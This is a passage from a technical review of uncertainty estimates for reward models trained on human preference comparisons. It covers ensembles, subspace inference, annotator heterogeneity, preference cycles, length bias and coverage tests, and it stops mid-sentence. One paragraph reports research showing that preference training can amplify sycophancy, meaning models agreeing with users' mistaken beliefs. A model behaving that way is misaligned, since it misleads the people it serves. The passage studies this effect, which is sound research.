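*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, which keeps a normal distribution over a small number of directions in parameter space. The method draws reward models from this distribution instead of training separate ensemble members.

The method first trains the network on a small set of comparisons and saves the parameters after each step. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which they moved. These directions form the columns of a matrix $A$, and every sampled model has parameters

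$$\theta = \theta_* + A u,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the end of the initial training and $u$ has 200 entries. An extended Kalman filter, which approximates a nonlinear model by a straight line at each step, then updates the distribution of $u$ after every new comparison.

The update closely resembles the gradient method from the previous section. Let $g$ be the gradient difference for the new pair, $w=p(1-p)$ the slope of the sigmoid, and $V$ the variance that the filter assumes for the label. The inverse covariance of $u$ grows by

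$$\frac{w^2}{V}\,(A^\top g)(A^\top g)^\top.$$

If $V$ equals $w$, this is the usual term of the information matrix, computed with projected gradients. Zhou and Biyik specify $V$ in advance, so their weighting can differ from the one the Bradley–Terry likelihood implies.

The tests of PreferenceEKF used 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking robots and mazes, with 60 comparisons per task and artificial labels generated from a Bradley–Terry model. The reward models had two hidden layers of 64 units. Averaged over the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than a five-member ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and sampling of the last layer. It also ran about five times faster than the ensemble. PreferenceEKF sampled 100 models while the ensemble had only five, but it still did best when every method used five. On one task with three seeds, it had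 the lowest calibration error, but the ensemble had a better Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities).

Active selection by expected information gain did at least as well as random selection for all five methods, unlike in Gleave and Irving's experiment. This difference fits Gleave and Irving's explanation, because the reward models here did not start from a shared pretrained language model, but the task and the selection rule also differed.

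Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models at the scale of large language models. Memory is one obstacle, because $A$ would have 1.4 trillion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters and 200 directions. Restricting $A$ to 70 million LoRA parameters reduces this to 14 billion.

The choice of directions may be a more basic problem. In a linear model, gradient descent moves the weights only along feature differences in the training data. If no early comparison had responses that differed in formality, $A$ would contain no formality direction, and all sampled models would give formality the same weight. Random directions avoid this gap. In a test on one task, they matched or beat the learned directions once the subspace was large enough.

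### Models that output a mean and a variance

Another approach is to train a single network to output two numbers for each response, a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$. This takes little more compute than an ordinary reward model, but $\tau$ generally measures label noise.

The reason is easiest to see when people give ratings instead of comparisons. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train a model called URM on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness. For a rating $R$, the loss from a normal likelihood is, up to a constant,

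$$\log\tau+\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero gives $\tau^2$ as the average of $(R-\mu)^2$. If half the raters give a response 2 and half give it 4, the best fit is $\mu=3$ and $\tau=1$, whether there are ten ratings or ten thousand. More data make both estimates more precise but do not reduce $\tau$.

Lou and colleagues also tried training the model by drawing a reward from the predicted distribution, which has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and minimising its squared distance from the rating $R$. The average loss is $(\mu-R)^2+\tau^2$, so training pushes $\tau$ to zero however much the raters disagree. This version scored higher on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, but they used the likelihood version to study uncertainty.

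Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train a similar model, PURM, on comparisons. They average the Bradley–Terry probability over the two reward distributions:

$$P=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(t)\big],\qquad t\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \tau_1^2+\tau_2^2\big).$$

If a share $q$ of people choose the first response, the average log-likelihood per vote is $q\log P+(1-q)\log(1-P)$, which is highest when $P=q$. The mean and variance affect the likelihood only through $P$. For example, a mean gap of 1 with no variance gives a 73% preference, and so does a mean gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 2.8. Even with a million votes on that pair, we could not distinguish the two. The combination of mean and variance that the network learns depends on its architecture, its training path and what it has learned from other pairs.

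During training, a correct prediction lowers the variance and a wrong one raises it, which Sun, Cheng and colleagues explain by the curvature of the sigmoid. The variance therefore tends to be larger for pairs where people often disagree with the predicted order. Once $P$ matches the observed share, these increases and decreases cancel, and further votes leave the variance unchanged.

The PURM paper describes a test that reversed a growing fraction of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, while the standard deviation of five ordinary reward models did not follow that pattern. The paper counts this against the ensemble, but the pattern is that of label noise, which is greatest when half the labels are reversed. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should not peak at an even split, because the standard error of an estimated reward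 gap is smallest there for a given number of votes. With 100 votes, it is 0.20 when people split evenly and 0.33 when 90% agree.

PURM does not use $\tau$ directly as its uncertainty score. It averages the overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\tau_1\tau_2}{\tau_1^2+\tau_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\tau_1^2+\tau_2^2)}\right).$$

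Two responses with equal means and $\tau=1$ have an overlap of 1. If one mean is 4 units higher, the overlap falls to 0.14, so an unusually high score counts as certain even if it is wrong. If the means stay equal but one response's $\tau$ rises to 10, the overlap also falls, to 0.44.

In a second test, Sun, Cheng and colleagues found higher overlap on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat data, while the ensemble's standard deviation was similar everywhere. The higher overlap may not reflect a larger $\tau$, because overlap also rises when a model gives all responses in an unfamiliar domain nearly the same mean. The researchers computed the ensemble's standard deviation from raw scores, so offsets between members could have hidden differences between domains.

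To also measure epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three URMs with different seeds and take the largest difference between their rewards. The differences were larger on arithmetic problems, which they used as unfamiliar data, than on ordinary prompts. Because ratings fix the level of the scores, these differences do not include the arbitrary offsets left by training on comparisons. With comparisons, the sigmoid already accounts for label noise, and a separate variance output cannot be identified from votes on a single pair.

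## Checking the assumptions about annotators, the preference model and the data

Intervals from an information matrix and from an ensemble both rely on the assumption that comparisons are independent choices by interchangeable people whose preferences follow one Bradley–Terry model. Real comparisons violate this assumption in several ways. Some violations only make the interval too narrow, which a better variance formula can correct. Others bias the estimate itself, so more data narrow the interval around a wrong value.

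### Annotators who differ in consistency

The plain Bradley–Terry model assumes that all annotators respond equally sharply to a reward gap. Suppose half of them choose as if every gap were twice as large, and the other half as if every gap were half as large. For a true gap of 1, 75% of all choices favour the better response, and for a true gap of 3, 91% do. A model that pools the choices estimates these gaps as 1.11 and 2.28, so the second gap looks about twice as large as the first when it is three times as large.

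Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap by a rationality term that depends on the annotator $a$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, a) = \sigma\big(s(a)\,\theta^\top z\big), \qquad s(a) = v_0(a) + \gamma^\top v(a).$$

Here $v_0$ and $v$ are known features of the annotator, such as age or education, and $\gamma$ is unknown. When the gap is 1, a person with $s = 2$ chooses the better response 88% of the time and a person with $s = 0.5$ does so 62% of the time. Someone with $s = 0$ chooses at random, and someone with a negative $s$ tends to choose the worse response.

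As with the noise scale in the first section, multiplying $s$ by a constant and dividing $\theta$ by the same constant changes no probability. The term $v_0$ prevents this rescaling because its coefficient is one by definition. The exception is when $v_0$ is a weighted sum of the features in $v$, since adjusting $\gamma$ could then offset the fixed coefficient. The unit of reward also changes, because a reward gap is now the log-odds for an annotator with $s = 1$.

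The negative log-likelihood is convex in $\theta$ for fixed $\gamma$ and convex in $\gamma$ for fixed $\theta$, but not in both together. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore alternate between a gradient step on $\theta$ and a gradient step on $\gamma$. They prove that after $T$ rounds, with high probability, the squared error is at most

$$\rho^T b^2 + \frac{c\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\rho)\,n}, \qquad \rho < 1,$$

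where $b$ limits the distance between the starting values and the truth. The first term is the remaining optimisation error and the second is sampling error. The proof needs a start near the true values and only weak interaction between the two sets of parameters. The update formulas printed in the paper leave out $v_0$, and anyone who implements them should put it back.

With enough rounds and comparisons, the estimates are jointly normal around the truth. Write $w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$ as before, and define

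$$A = \sum_i w_i s_i^2\, z_i z_i^\top, \quad D = \sum_i w_i(\theta^\top z_i)^2\, v_i v_i^\top, \quad C = \sum_i w_i s_i(\theta^\top z_i)\, z_i v_i^\top.$$

The covariance of $\hat\theta$ is then approximately $(A - C D^{-1} C^\top)^{-1}$. If we knew every annotator's rationality, it would be $A^{-1}$. The matrix $C D^{-1} C^\top$ is the information lost by estimating $\gamma$, and this loss widens the interval.

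For example, suppose 100 people each compare two responses that differ by one unit of detail, and the true gap is 1. If everyone has a known rationality $s = 1$, the margin is ±0.44. Now suppose 50 of them belong to a group whose rationality we must estimate. We can estimate only the product of that group's rationality and the weight on detail from their choices, not the weight itself, so the margin rises to ±0.63. With several features, the group's choices would still help us estimate the weights relative to each other.

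Liu, Lu and Sun checked the intervals on simulated data with three reward weights and two rationality parameters. They ran 2,000 trials for the parameters and also measured coverage for the rewards of four responses.

| Comparisons | Coverage for parameters | Coverage for rewards | Average length for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.8% | 91.7% to 94.3% | 2.55 |
| 400 | 94.8% | 92.2% to 92.3% | 1.64 |
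| 600 | 95.2% | 94.9% to 95.3% | 1.26 |

The reward intervals' coverage was up to three percentage points below the nominal level when there were fewer than 600 comparisons, or 120 per parameter. The simulated annotators followed the fitted model exactly, so the test supports the formula but doesn't show whether real annotators follow the model.

The real data came from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses from various language models. The scores were converted into 42,306 comparisons, and the reward model was trained on 80% of them, using 2,048 features from a small language model. That is about 16 training comparisons per parameter, far fewer than in the simulations.

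They then tested whether the rewards differed between pairs of answers from two other models, Zephyr and Dolly. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the gap ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so they recorded a tie. For two cocktail recipes it ran from 0.38 to 2.71, so they recorded a win for Zephyr. Over 805 prompts, Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%, counting ties as half, so it had only six more wins than losses.

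These gap intervals have the wrong width. Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that the answers are independent because different models wrote them. But both rewards depend on the same $\hat\theta$, so the gap needs the direct formula given earlier. Adding variances makes the interval too wide when the two errors are positively correlated, and too narrow, by a factor of at most 1.4, when they are negatively correlated. Answers to the same prompt usually share features, which tends to make the correlation positive, so the direct formula might have turned many of the ties into wins or losses.

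### Annotators who want different things

A rationality term $s$ lets people differ in how consistently they choose, but everyone with a positive $s$ still ranks responses the same way. If one group likes detail and another likes brevity, while both value accuracy, no single $\theta$ describes both groups. A reward model can instead have separate weights for each group, with a penalty that pulls the groups' weights together when data are scarce. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of mental-health decisions, uses a simpler hierarchical model in which each expert has an offset and a slope. It restricts the slopes to between 0.5 and 2 to prevent the model from fitting contradictory answers with extreme slopes.

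Without annotator identities, pairwise comparisons cannot determine which preferences the annotators hold. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A, even though B is the favourite of half the second population and of nobody in the first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general proof of this and notes that identifying the preferences requires rankings of at least three responses.

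Disagreement between annotators is weak evidence that their tastes differ, because people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 judgements after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Two independent choices would agree at that rate if each had an 80% chance of favouring the same response. The sample is small, and the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points. Still, repeating some judgements is an easy way to separate individual inconsistency from differences between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes also varying the wording and the order of the responses, to find choices that depend on presentation.

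### When no reward function fits the choices

Log-odds add under the Bradley–Terry model, so if A beats B with log-odds of 1 and B beats C with log-odds of 1, A must beat C with log-odds of 2. The log-odds must therefore sum to zero around any cycle of responses. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that rewards exist for a connected set of comparisons exactly when this condition holds.

*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) points out that a group can violate this condition even if each member is consistent. If a third of a population ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The cycle sum is 2.1 instead of zero. With a hundred votes on each pair, the standard error of the estimated sum would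 be 0.37, so collecting repeated votes on some triples is a practical test. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* finds cycles larger than sampling noise would produce.

Labels from language models need the same check. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a weaker condition, which also holds for models with other noise distributions: if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C at least as strongly as in either of those comparisons. The preferences of every language model tested violated this condition significantly.

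Training will still produce a reward model from such data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it converges to the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. An interval then describes the uncertainty in these best-fitting rewards.

An example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows how misleading that parameter can be. A is better than B, and B is better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, so the majority is right on every pair. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, however, the best fit puts B's reward 0.12 above A's. With 10,000 votes per pair, the 95% interval for A's reward minus B's runs from about −0.16 to −0.09, whereas the actual log-odds of choosing A over B are 0.4.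 The fit would have put A first if people had compared A and B four times as often as the other pairs, so the ranking depends on the sampling plan even with unlimited data.

Statisticians often recommend a robust variance, also called a sandwich variance, when a model may be wrong:

$$H^{-1}\Big(\sum_i (Y_i - \hat p_i)^2\, z_i z_i^\top\Big)H^{-1}.$$

The sandwich estimator replaces the variance that the model predicts for each choice with the squared error that occurred. If the comparisons are independent and the sample is large, the resulting interval covers the best-fitting parameter at the stated rate, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. The estimator does not bring that parameter closer to the truth. In the example with A, B and C, it changes the margin by less than 1%.

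One partial fix is to choose the target explicitly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) first estimates the preference probabilities flexibly, then defines scores by fitting the log-odds of those probabilities with equal weight on every pair. The target no longer depends on how often people compared each pair, though in the example it would still rank B above A. If cycles matter for the decision, reporting intervals for the pairwise probabilities avoids the problem.

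Assuming the wrong noise distribution can also bias the estimated scores. In simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), maximum likelihood, which assumed standard logistic noise, had a bias above 0.16 for one item's score when that assumption was wrong. An estimator that learned the noise distribution from the data had almost no bias in that case, but it was usually more biased than maximum likelihood when the noise was logistic. Part of the 0.16 bias may reflect a difference in scale, because the normal noise in one simulation had a smaller spread than logistic noise.

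Some datasets violate the preference model's assumptions because of how they are built. Developers often sample $N$ responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with another response from the same batch. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that if the judge never errs, the better response wins every comparison and an unrestricted model can always improve its fit by enlarging the reward gaps. The size of the fitted gaps, and of $H$, then depends on the penalty or on when training stops.

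Drawing the rejected response independently makes the Bradley–Terry model exact, but the reward it recovers depends on $N$. A response better than a fraction $F$ of the alternatives has a reward of about $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant. The best response's reward therefore exceeds the median response's by 2.1 when $N=4$ and by 10.4 when $N=16$. An interval for this reward can be accurate even though the reward doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another.

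### Biases that annotators share

Suppose long and short answers to a set of prompts are equally good, but annotators choose the long one 53% of the time. The true quality gap is zero, but the fitted gap approaches 0.12 as the number of votes grows. If we treat the votes as independent, we can calculate how often the Wald interval contains the true gap.

| Comparisons | Margin | Chance of containing the true gap |
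|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.39 | 91% |
| 1,000 | ±0.12 | 53% |
| 10,000 | ±0.04 | Below 0.1% |

The interval becomes less trustworthy as it narrows. The variance formulas above don't help, and neither does a larger ensemble, because all its members learn from the same votes. The Bradley–Terry model may also fit perfectly, in which case the cycle test won't reveal a problem.

There is strong evidence that annotators favour longer responses, though the effect varies in size and sometimes reverses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which the responses annotators chose tended to be longer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest effect. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, annotators tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

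Reward models can also exaggerate patterns in annotators' choices. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), features such as verbosity and list formatting had an average correlation of 0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older reward model favours verbose answers while some newer ones penalise them, so subtracting a standard length penalty could worsen the bias in those newer models. A useful test from that paper is to lengthen correct answers to school mathematics problems without changing the result, then check whether the reward changes enough to put a wrong answer first.

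That test detects a bias in the reward model, but correcting a bias in the annotators requires other evidence about what is good. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that for any candidate reward function, some set of annotators' default tendencies reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. Comparisons from experts with more time, or answers that someone can verify, can supply the missing evidence. If a separate experiment estimates the effect of length, developers can subtract the estimate from the gap and add its variance to the gap's variance.

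Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that a small shared bias can have a large effect because policy training exponentiates reward errors. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward bias of 0.12 towards long answers raises their share from 50% to 77% if rewards are otherwise equal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a shared taste for agreement with the user's mistaken beliefs. They prove that weak optimisation increases such agreement whenever the agreement has a positive average covariance with the learned reward under the starting policy. Rewards that favoured agreement were common in their experiments.

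### Repeated annotators and prompts

Comparisons by the same person share that person's tastes, and comparisons on the same prompt share its peculiarities. If errors within a group of $m$ comparisons have correlation $\rho$, the variance of an average grows by the design effect

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

PRISM has about 28 comparisons per annotator. A correlation of 0.1 between an annotator's comparisons would give a design effect of 3.7, and a nominal 95% interval would cover the truth about 69% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who each make one judgement, working in groups of 200 under shared conditions. If judgements within a group had the same correlation, all 1,000 would carry only as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured such correlations for preference annotators, so both calculations are illustrations.

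For a reward gap, the effect depends on whether the shared errors push the weights in the same direction. The clustered variance introduced earlier for split rankings measures this if we sum $(Y_i - p_i)z_i$ within each annotator instead of within each ranking. If both annotators and prompts repeat, we can add the middle matrices for the two groupings and subtract the one for comparisons that share both. An ensemble should likewise resample annotators, keeping each annotator's comparisons together. These methods need many groups, so five vendors are too few to estimate the effect of working conditions shared by annotators at the same vendor.

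Clustering matters most for characteristics that do not vary within a person. Liu, Lu and Sun report that being aged 45 to 54 changes the rationality term by 0.252, with an interval from 0.247 to 0.257. More comparisons by the same people add little information about how age groups differ. The interval also looks too narrow even if all the choices were independent. If $s$ is typically near 1, about 34,000 comparisons cannot give a margin below 0.016 under their model, even if every annotator belonged to that age group, yet the reported margin is 0.005.

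### Comparisons chosen in light of earlier answers

The Wald interval assumes that the information matrix does not depend on random variation in the answers. Suppose two responses are equally good, and a team collects 20 votes on them. If the first response is behind, the team stops collecting votes but keeps the 20 it has. Otherwise, it collects 80 more. The extra votes dilute a lucky lead for the first response but never an unlucky deficit, so its estimated advantage averages about −0.14 instead of zero.

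Adaptive collection can also reduce coverage. Stopping once the interval excludes zero reduces it even with few checks. With a check after each of ten equal batches, the final interval misses a true gap of zero 19% of the time. Choosing pairs by their features alone does not reduce coverage, because the choice doesn't depend on the annotators' answers. If an algorithm refits the network between batches, its choices do depend on the answers, because the gradients and the weights $w_i$ change with each fit.

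The confidence sets of Lee and colleagues, which rest on a martingale argument, remain valid when data are collected adaptively. In the earlier calculations, they were four to six times as wide as fixed-sample intervals that also cover every pair at once, so matching their width would take roughly 17 to 34 times as many comparisons. They also require each choice to follow the Bradley–Terry model given everything that came before, and an annotator with a persistent personal taste violates that condition.

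Another approach is to keep some randomness in how comparisons are collected. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, rank language models with an algorithm that first mixes random comparisons with promising ones, then concentrates on the promising ones. They prove that their estimates are asymptotically normal despite the dependence in the data, so the usual confidence intervals can be used. Their theory assumes that the list of models is fixed and that prompts arrive independently of earlier answers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar progress for simpler problems, including for algorithms that always choose the option with the highest upper bound. Liu and colleagues describe valid inference for reward models with adaptive data and differing annotators as a largely open problem.

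A simple safeguard is to choose a fifth of the comparisons at random and compute the reported interval from a model fitted only to them. If they are as informative as the rest, this interval is about 2.2 times as wide as one from the full dataset. The martingale bound widens the interval more, but fitting to a fifth of the data leaves fewer comparisons per feature.

### Responses unlike the training pairs

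Policy training produces responses that the comparisons may not represent. To see what an interval can detect, write the true gap for a new pair as $\theta^\top z + e$, where $e$ is whatever the features cannot express. The error of the estimated gap is then

$$(\hat\theta - \theta)^\top z - e.$$

The interval's width describes only the first term. It grows, as it should, in poorly measured directions, such as formality in the earlier example. But if a policy learns to add invented references and the features represent them just as they represent real ones, the error from missing this distinction is entirely in $e$, so the width stays near zero, as it did for the flawed proof in the discussion of last-layer features.

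Even when the features capture a difference between two responses, the reward model can also extrapolate its effect wrongly. In the earlier example, detail had a weight of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2, estimated from pairs that differed by one unit. For a pair that differs by seven units, the interval is 2.8 ± 2.7. With 10,000 such comparisons instead of 100, it would be about 2.8 ± 0.27. If people like some extra detail but dislike a great deal of it, as the length preferences in *Cheems* suggest, the true gap could be negative, and the additional data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

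Unmeasured directions can be found by comparing $z^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}z$ between the policy's responses and the training pairs. A marked increase for the policy's responses is a warning, but an ordinary value is weaker evidence of safety because $e$ could still be large. Recomputing the width with features from another layer or a different pretrained model may reveal a distinction absent from the first set.

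Ensembles have the same limitation. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train two policies to search for pairs on which an ensemble disagrees. In small experiments with an artificial judge, the search found more pairs on which the members disagreed strongly and the majority was wrong. They caution that the members may also agree on an incorrect preference, and a search for disagreement would miss such pairs.

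Only new labels can reveal an error that neither the features nor the ensemble detects. Those labels should come from pairs of responses that the current policy produces, with some pairs chosen at random regardless of their estimated uncertainty. Conformal methods need such labels too, because they set an interval's width from errors on held-out data, and errors on old responses may not resemble errors on new ones.

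## Testing the bounds and recalibrating them on held-out data

We cannot observe the true reward of a response, so we cannot count how many intervals contain it. Held-out data record people's choices instead, each coded as 0 or 1. If an interval puts a preference probability between 65% and 80%, both possible values lie outside the interval, whether or not it contains the true probability.

Collecting more held-out choices does not help if each pair appears only once. Suppose people in one population split evenly on every pair of responses. In another, everyone agrees about every pair, but which response they prefer is as unpredictable as a coin toss. With one vote per pair, no test can distinguish the two populations' data. Yet an interval of 49% to 51% for the share of people who prefer a given response is right for every pair in the first population and wrong for every pair in the second.

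*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves that if inputs never repeat, any interval guaranteed without assumptions to cover the preference probability 95% of the time must also contain the 0-or-1 label 95% of the time. For evenly split pairs, the interval's average width is at least 0.95 out of a possible 1, however much data we collect.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that assumption-free intervals do shrink when there are only finitely many possible inputs, because inputs then repeat. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that the intervals can shrink to zero only if the effective number of distinct inputs is smaller than the square of the sample size, which is roughly the point at which inputs start to repeat by chance. For 62,000 comparisons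 the limit is 3.8 billion pairs, but freely written responses almost never coincide, so researchers have to collect repeats deliberately. Without repeats, a test must assume something about how pairs relate to each other, as the Bradley–Terry model with fixed features does.

### Ways to test coverage

| Test | What stands in for the true gap | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a known reward | The gap that generated the artificial choices | Any way in which real choices differ from the simulated ones |
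| Gold reward model | The gold model's gap | Differences between the gold model and people |
| Repeated votes on the same pair | The share of people who chose each response | Biases that the voters share |
| Binned preference frequencies | The average choice over many pairs | Errors that cancel within a bin |

In a simulation, we fix a reward function, draw choices from it, fit the model, build the intervals and record which ones contain the true reward gap. We then repeat these steps with new choices from the same reward function. Keeping the real prompts, responses and features makes the simulation more relevant, because coverage depends on which directions in feature space the comparisons measure.

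The number of repetitions limits how precisely a simulation can measure coverage. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) reports coverage close to 95% over 100 repetitions, which gives a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points. Lu and colleagues used 500, for a margin of about ±2 points, and found that coverage approached 95% as the number of comparisons grew. Liu, Lu and Sun ran 2,000 parameter trials, for a margin of about ±1 point. Repeating a trial takes little compute for a linear head on a frozen model, but much more when each trial fine-tunes a network. A useful simulation also deliberately violates the assumptions, for example by giving each artificial annotator its own taste.

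A gold reward model provides a harder test, since the smaller model usually cannot represent its scores exactly. It can also score responses from a trained policy. Its preference labels must be sampled with Bradley–Terry probabilities for its reward gaps to be comparable with the fitted ones. If the higher-scoring response is always labelled as preferred, the size of the fitted gaps is arbitrary. An unrelated gold model also scores on a different scale. Liu, Lu and Sun score selected responses with Eurus-RM-7B, whose average scores in their experiment ran from about 210 to 390, while their own model's example scores lay between −0.1 and 1.4. Such a model can be used to compare selection rules, but not to check whether an interval contains the true reward.

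### Testing with repeated votes

Two votes on the same pair are enough to separate a model's error from label noise. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted preference probability, $p$ the true one, and $Y$ and $Y'$ the choices of two randomly selected people who did not contribute to the training data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat p)^2\big] = (p-\hat p)^2 + p(1-p), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat p)(Y'-\hat p)\big] = (p-\hat p)^2.$$

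The squared difference between one person's vote and the model's predicted probability equals, on average, the model's squared error plus label noise. Multiplying the differences for two people's votes on the same pair removes the label noise on average, because the two people choose independently. A single product varies widely, but the average over many pairs estimates the model's actual mean squared error.

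Suppose a model's estimated standard error is 0.2 for reward gaps near zero. The slope of the sigmoid there is 0.25, so the implied error in the preference probability is about 5 percentage points, or 0.0025 when squared. If the average product is 0.01, the typical error is 10 points and the intervals should be about twice as wide.

Collecting more votes per pair greatly reduces the total number of votes this test needs. If the errors on different pairs are independent, measuring an average squared error of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.0025 takes about 11,000 evenly split pairs with two votes each (22,000 votes), or about 130 pairs with 25 votes each (roughly 3,200 votes). With only 130 pairs, though, it matters more that they represent the responses of interest.

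For training, it may be better to label many pairs once than fewer pairs repeatedly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to predict the share of people who prefer each response. For the same total number of labels, training on 50,000 pairs with one label each gave better results than training on 5,000 pairs with ten each, although the training methods also differed. A developer might therefore collect one label per pair for training and several per pair for testing.

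Li and colleagues say that most datasets have too few annotators per pair, so they drew about 110,000 labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted with varied personas. Their test set has ten labels for each of 1,000 pairs. An average of ten votes has a variance of up to 0.025, so even perfect predictions would show some squared error against it. For a vote share $f$ based on $m$ votes, subtracting $f(1-f)/(m-1)$ from the squared difference between $f$ and the prediction removes this excess on average.

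Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected the necessary kind of human labels for *Artificial Hivemind*. Their dataset has 31,250 ratings and pairwise preferences for responses to open-ended requests, with 25 annotators per example. Reward models matched human ratings less well when annotators disagreed about the responses, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. A test that keeps only pairs with a clear majority would exclude these cases.

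### What binned frequencies can show

When each pair has only one vote, we can group pairs by the predicted probability that people choose the first response, then compare each group's average prediction with the share of pairs in which they did. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference across groups, weighted by group size. If a model predicts 70% for 200 pairs and people choose the first response in 130 of them, or 65%, that group's difference is 5 percentage points.

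A reward model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its individual predictions are inaccurate. Suppose it predicts 50% for 1,000 pairs. The true reward gap is 2 for half of them and −2 for the other half, so the true probabilities are 88% and 12%. People choose the first response about half the time overall, so the ECE is close to zero. But an interval of 0 ± 0.5 for the reward gap misses the true value for every pair.

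Grouping by other characteristics can expose such errors. For example, if we place the longer response first in every pair and compare the model's predictions with the annotators' choices, we can see whether the model overrates length relative to the annotators. We can also group by topic or interval width. We will still miss errors that cancel within every group we try.

### Coverage over training sets and over pairs

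The share of test pairs that one fitted model's intervals cover differs from coverage over repeated training sets. If the reward has only one feature, the error in every gap is the weight error times the pair's feature difference, and the width of every interval is proportional to that difference. The intervals from one fitted model therefore cover either every pair or none. Correct 95% intervals cover every pair for 95% of training sets and none for the other 5%.

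With two features, the results vary less. If we rescale the features by their standard errors and spread the test pairs evenly over all directions, about 85% of training sets give a model whose bounds cover every pair. For the other training sets, the bounds cover about two thirds of the pairs on average. With 100 features, the share of pairs covered is usually within about three percentage points of 95%. Real test pairs may differ mainly along a few directions, so a large model can behave more like the examples with one or two features.

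If one model's intervals cover 90% of 10,000 test pairs, the usual binomial formula gives a margin of only ±0.6 points. That margin describes how precisely we know this model's coverage on similar pairs. It does not establish that the interval method has 90% coverage, because all 10,000 results depend on one training set. We need several independently drawn training sets to evaluate the method, but this model's own coverage matters more when deciding whether to use the model.

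One check that doesn't require the true reward is to split the training comparisons at random into two halves and fit a model to each. If the intervals are right, the difference between the two models' estimates of the reward gap for a pair has variance $s_1^2+s_2^2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the reported standard errors. The squared difference divided by this variance should average about 1 over many splits and pairs. The halves substitute for new training sets, but they share labellers and prompts, so the check cannot detect a bias common to both. Each model also has fewer comparisons per feature, so a method that would work on the full dataset may fail on the halves.

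### RewardUQ's metrics

*RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, evaluates intervals using one choice per pair. Each method gives a response an estimated reward $\hat r$ and an uncertainty $u$, and the interval is $\hat r \pm c\,u$ for some multiplier $c$. A prediction is confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap, and true if the chosen response has the higher estimated reward. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs whose predictions are both confident and true, and the confident-false rate is the share whose predictions are confident but false.

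The ranking score combines these rates. If $W$ is the share of pairs in the right order, CT the confident-true rate and CF the confident-false rate, then

$$\mathrm{RS}_a = \frac{\mathrm{CT}}{W+a(1-W)}-\frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-W)+aW}.$$

With $a=0$, the score compares how often the model is confident when its predictions are true with how often it is confident when they are false, regardless of accuracy. With $a=1$, it is the rate of confident true predictions minus the rate of confident false ones. The study uses $a=0.2$.

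Suppose a reward model puts 70 of 100 held-out pairs in the right order. Changing the multiplier changes the counts as follows.

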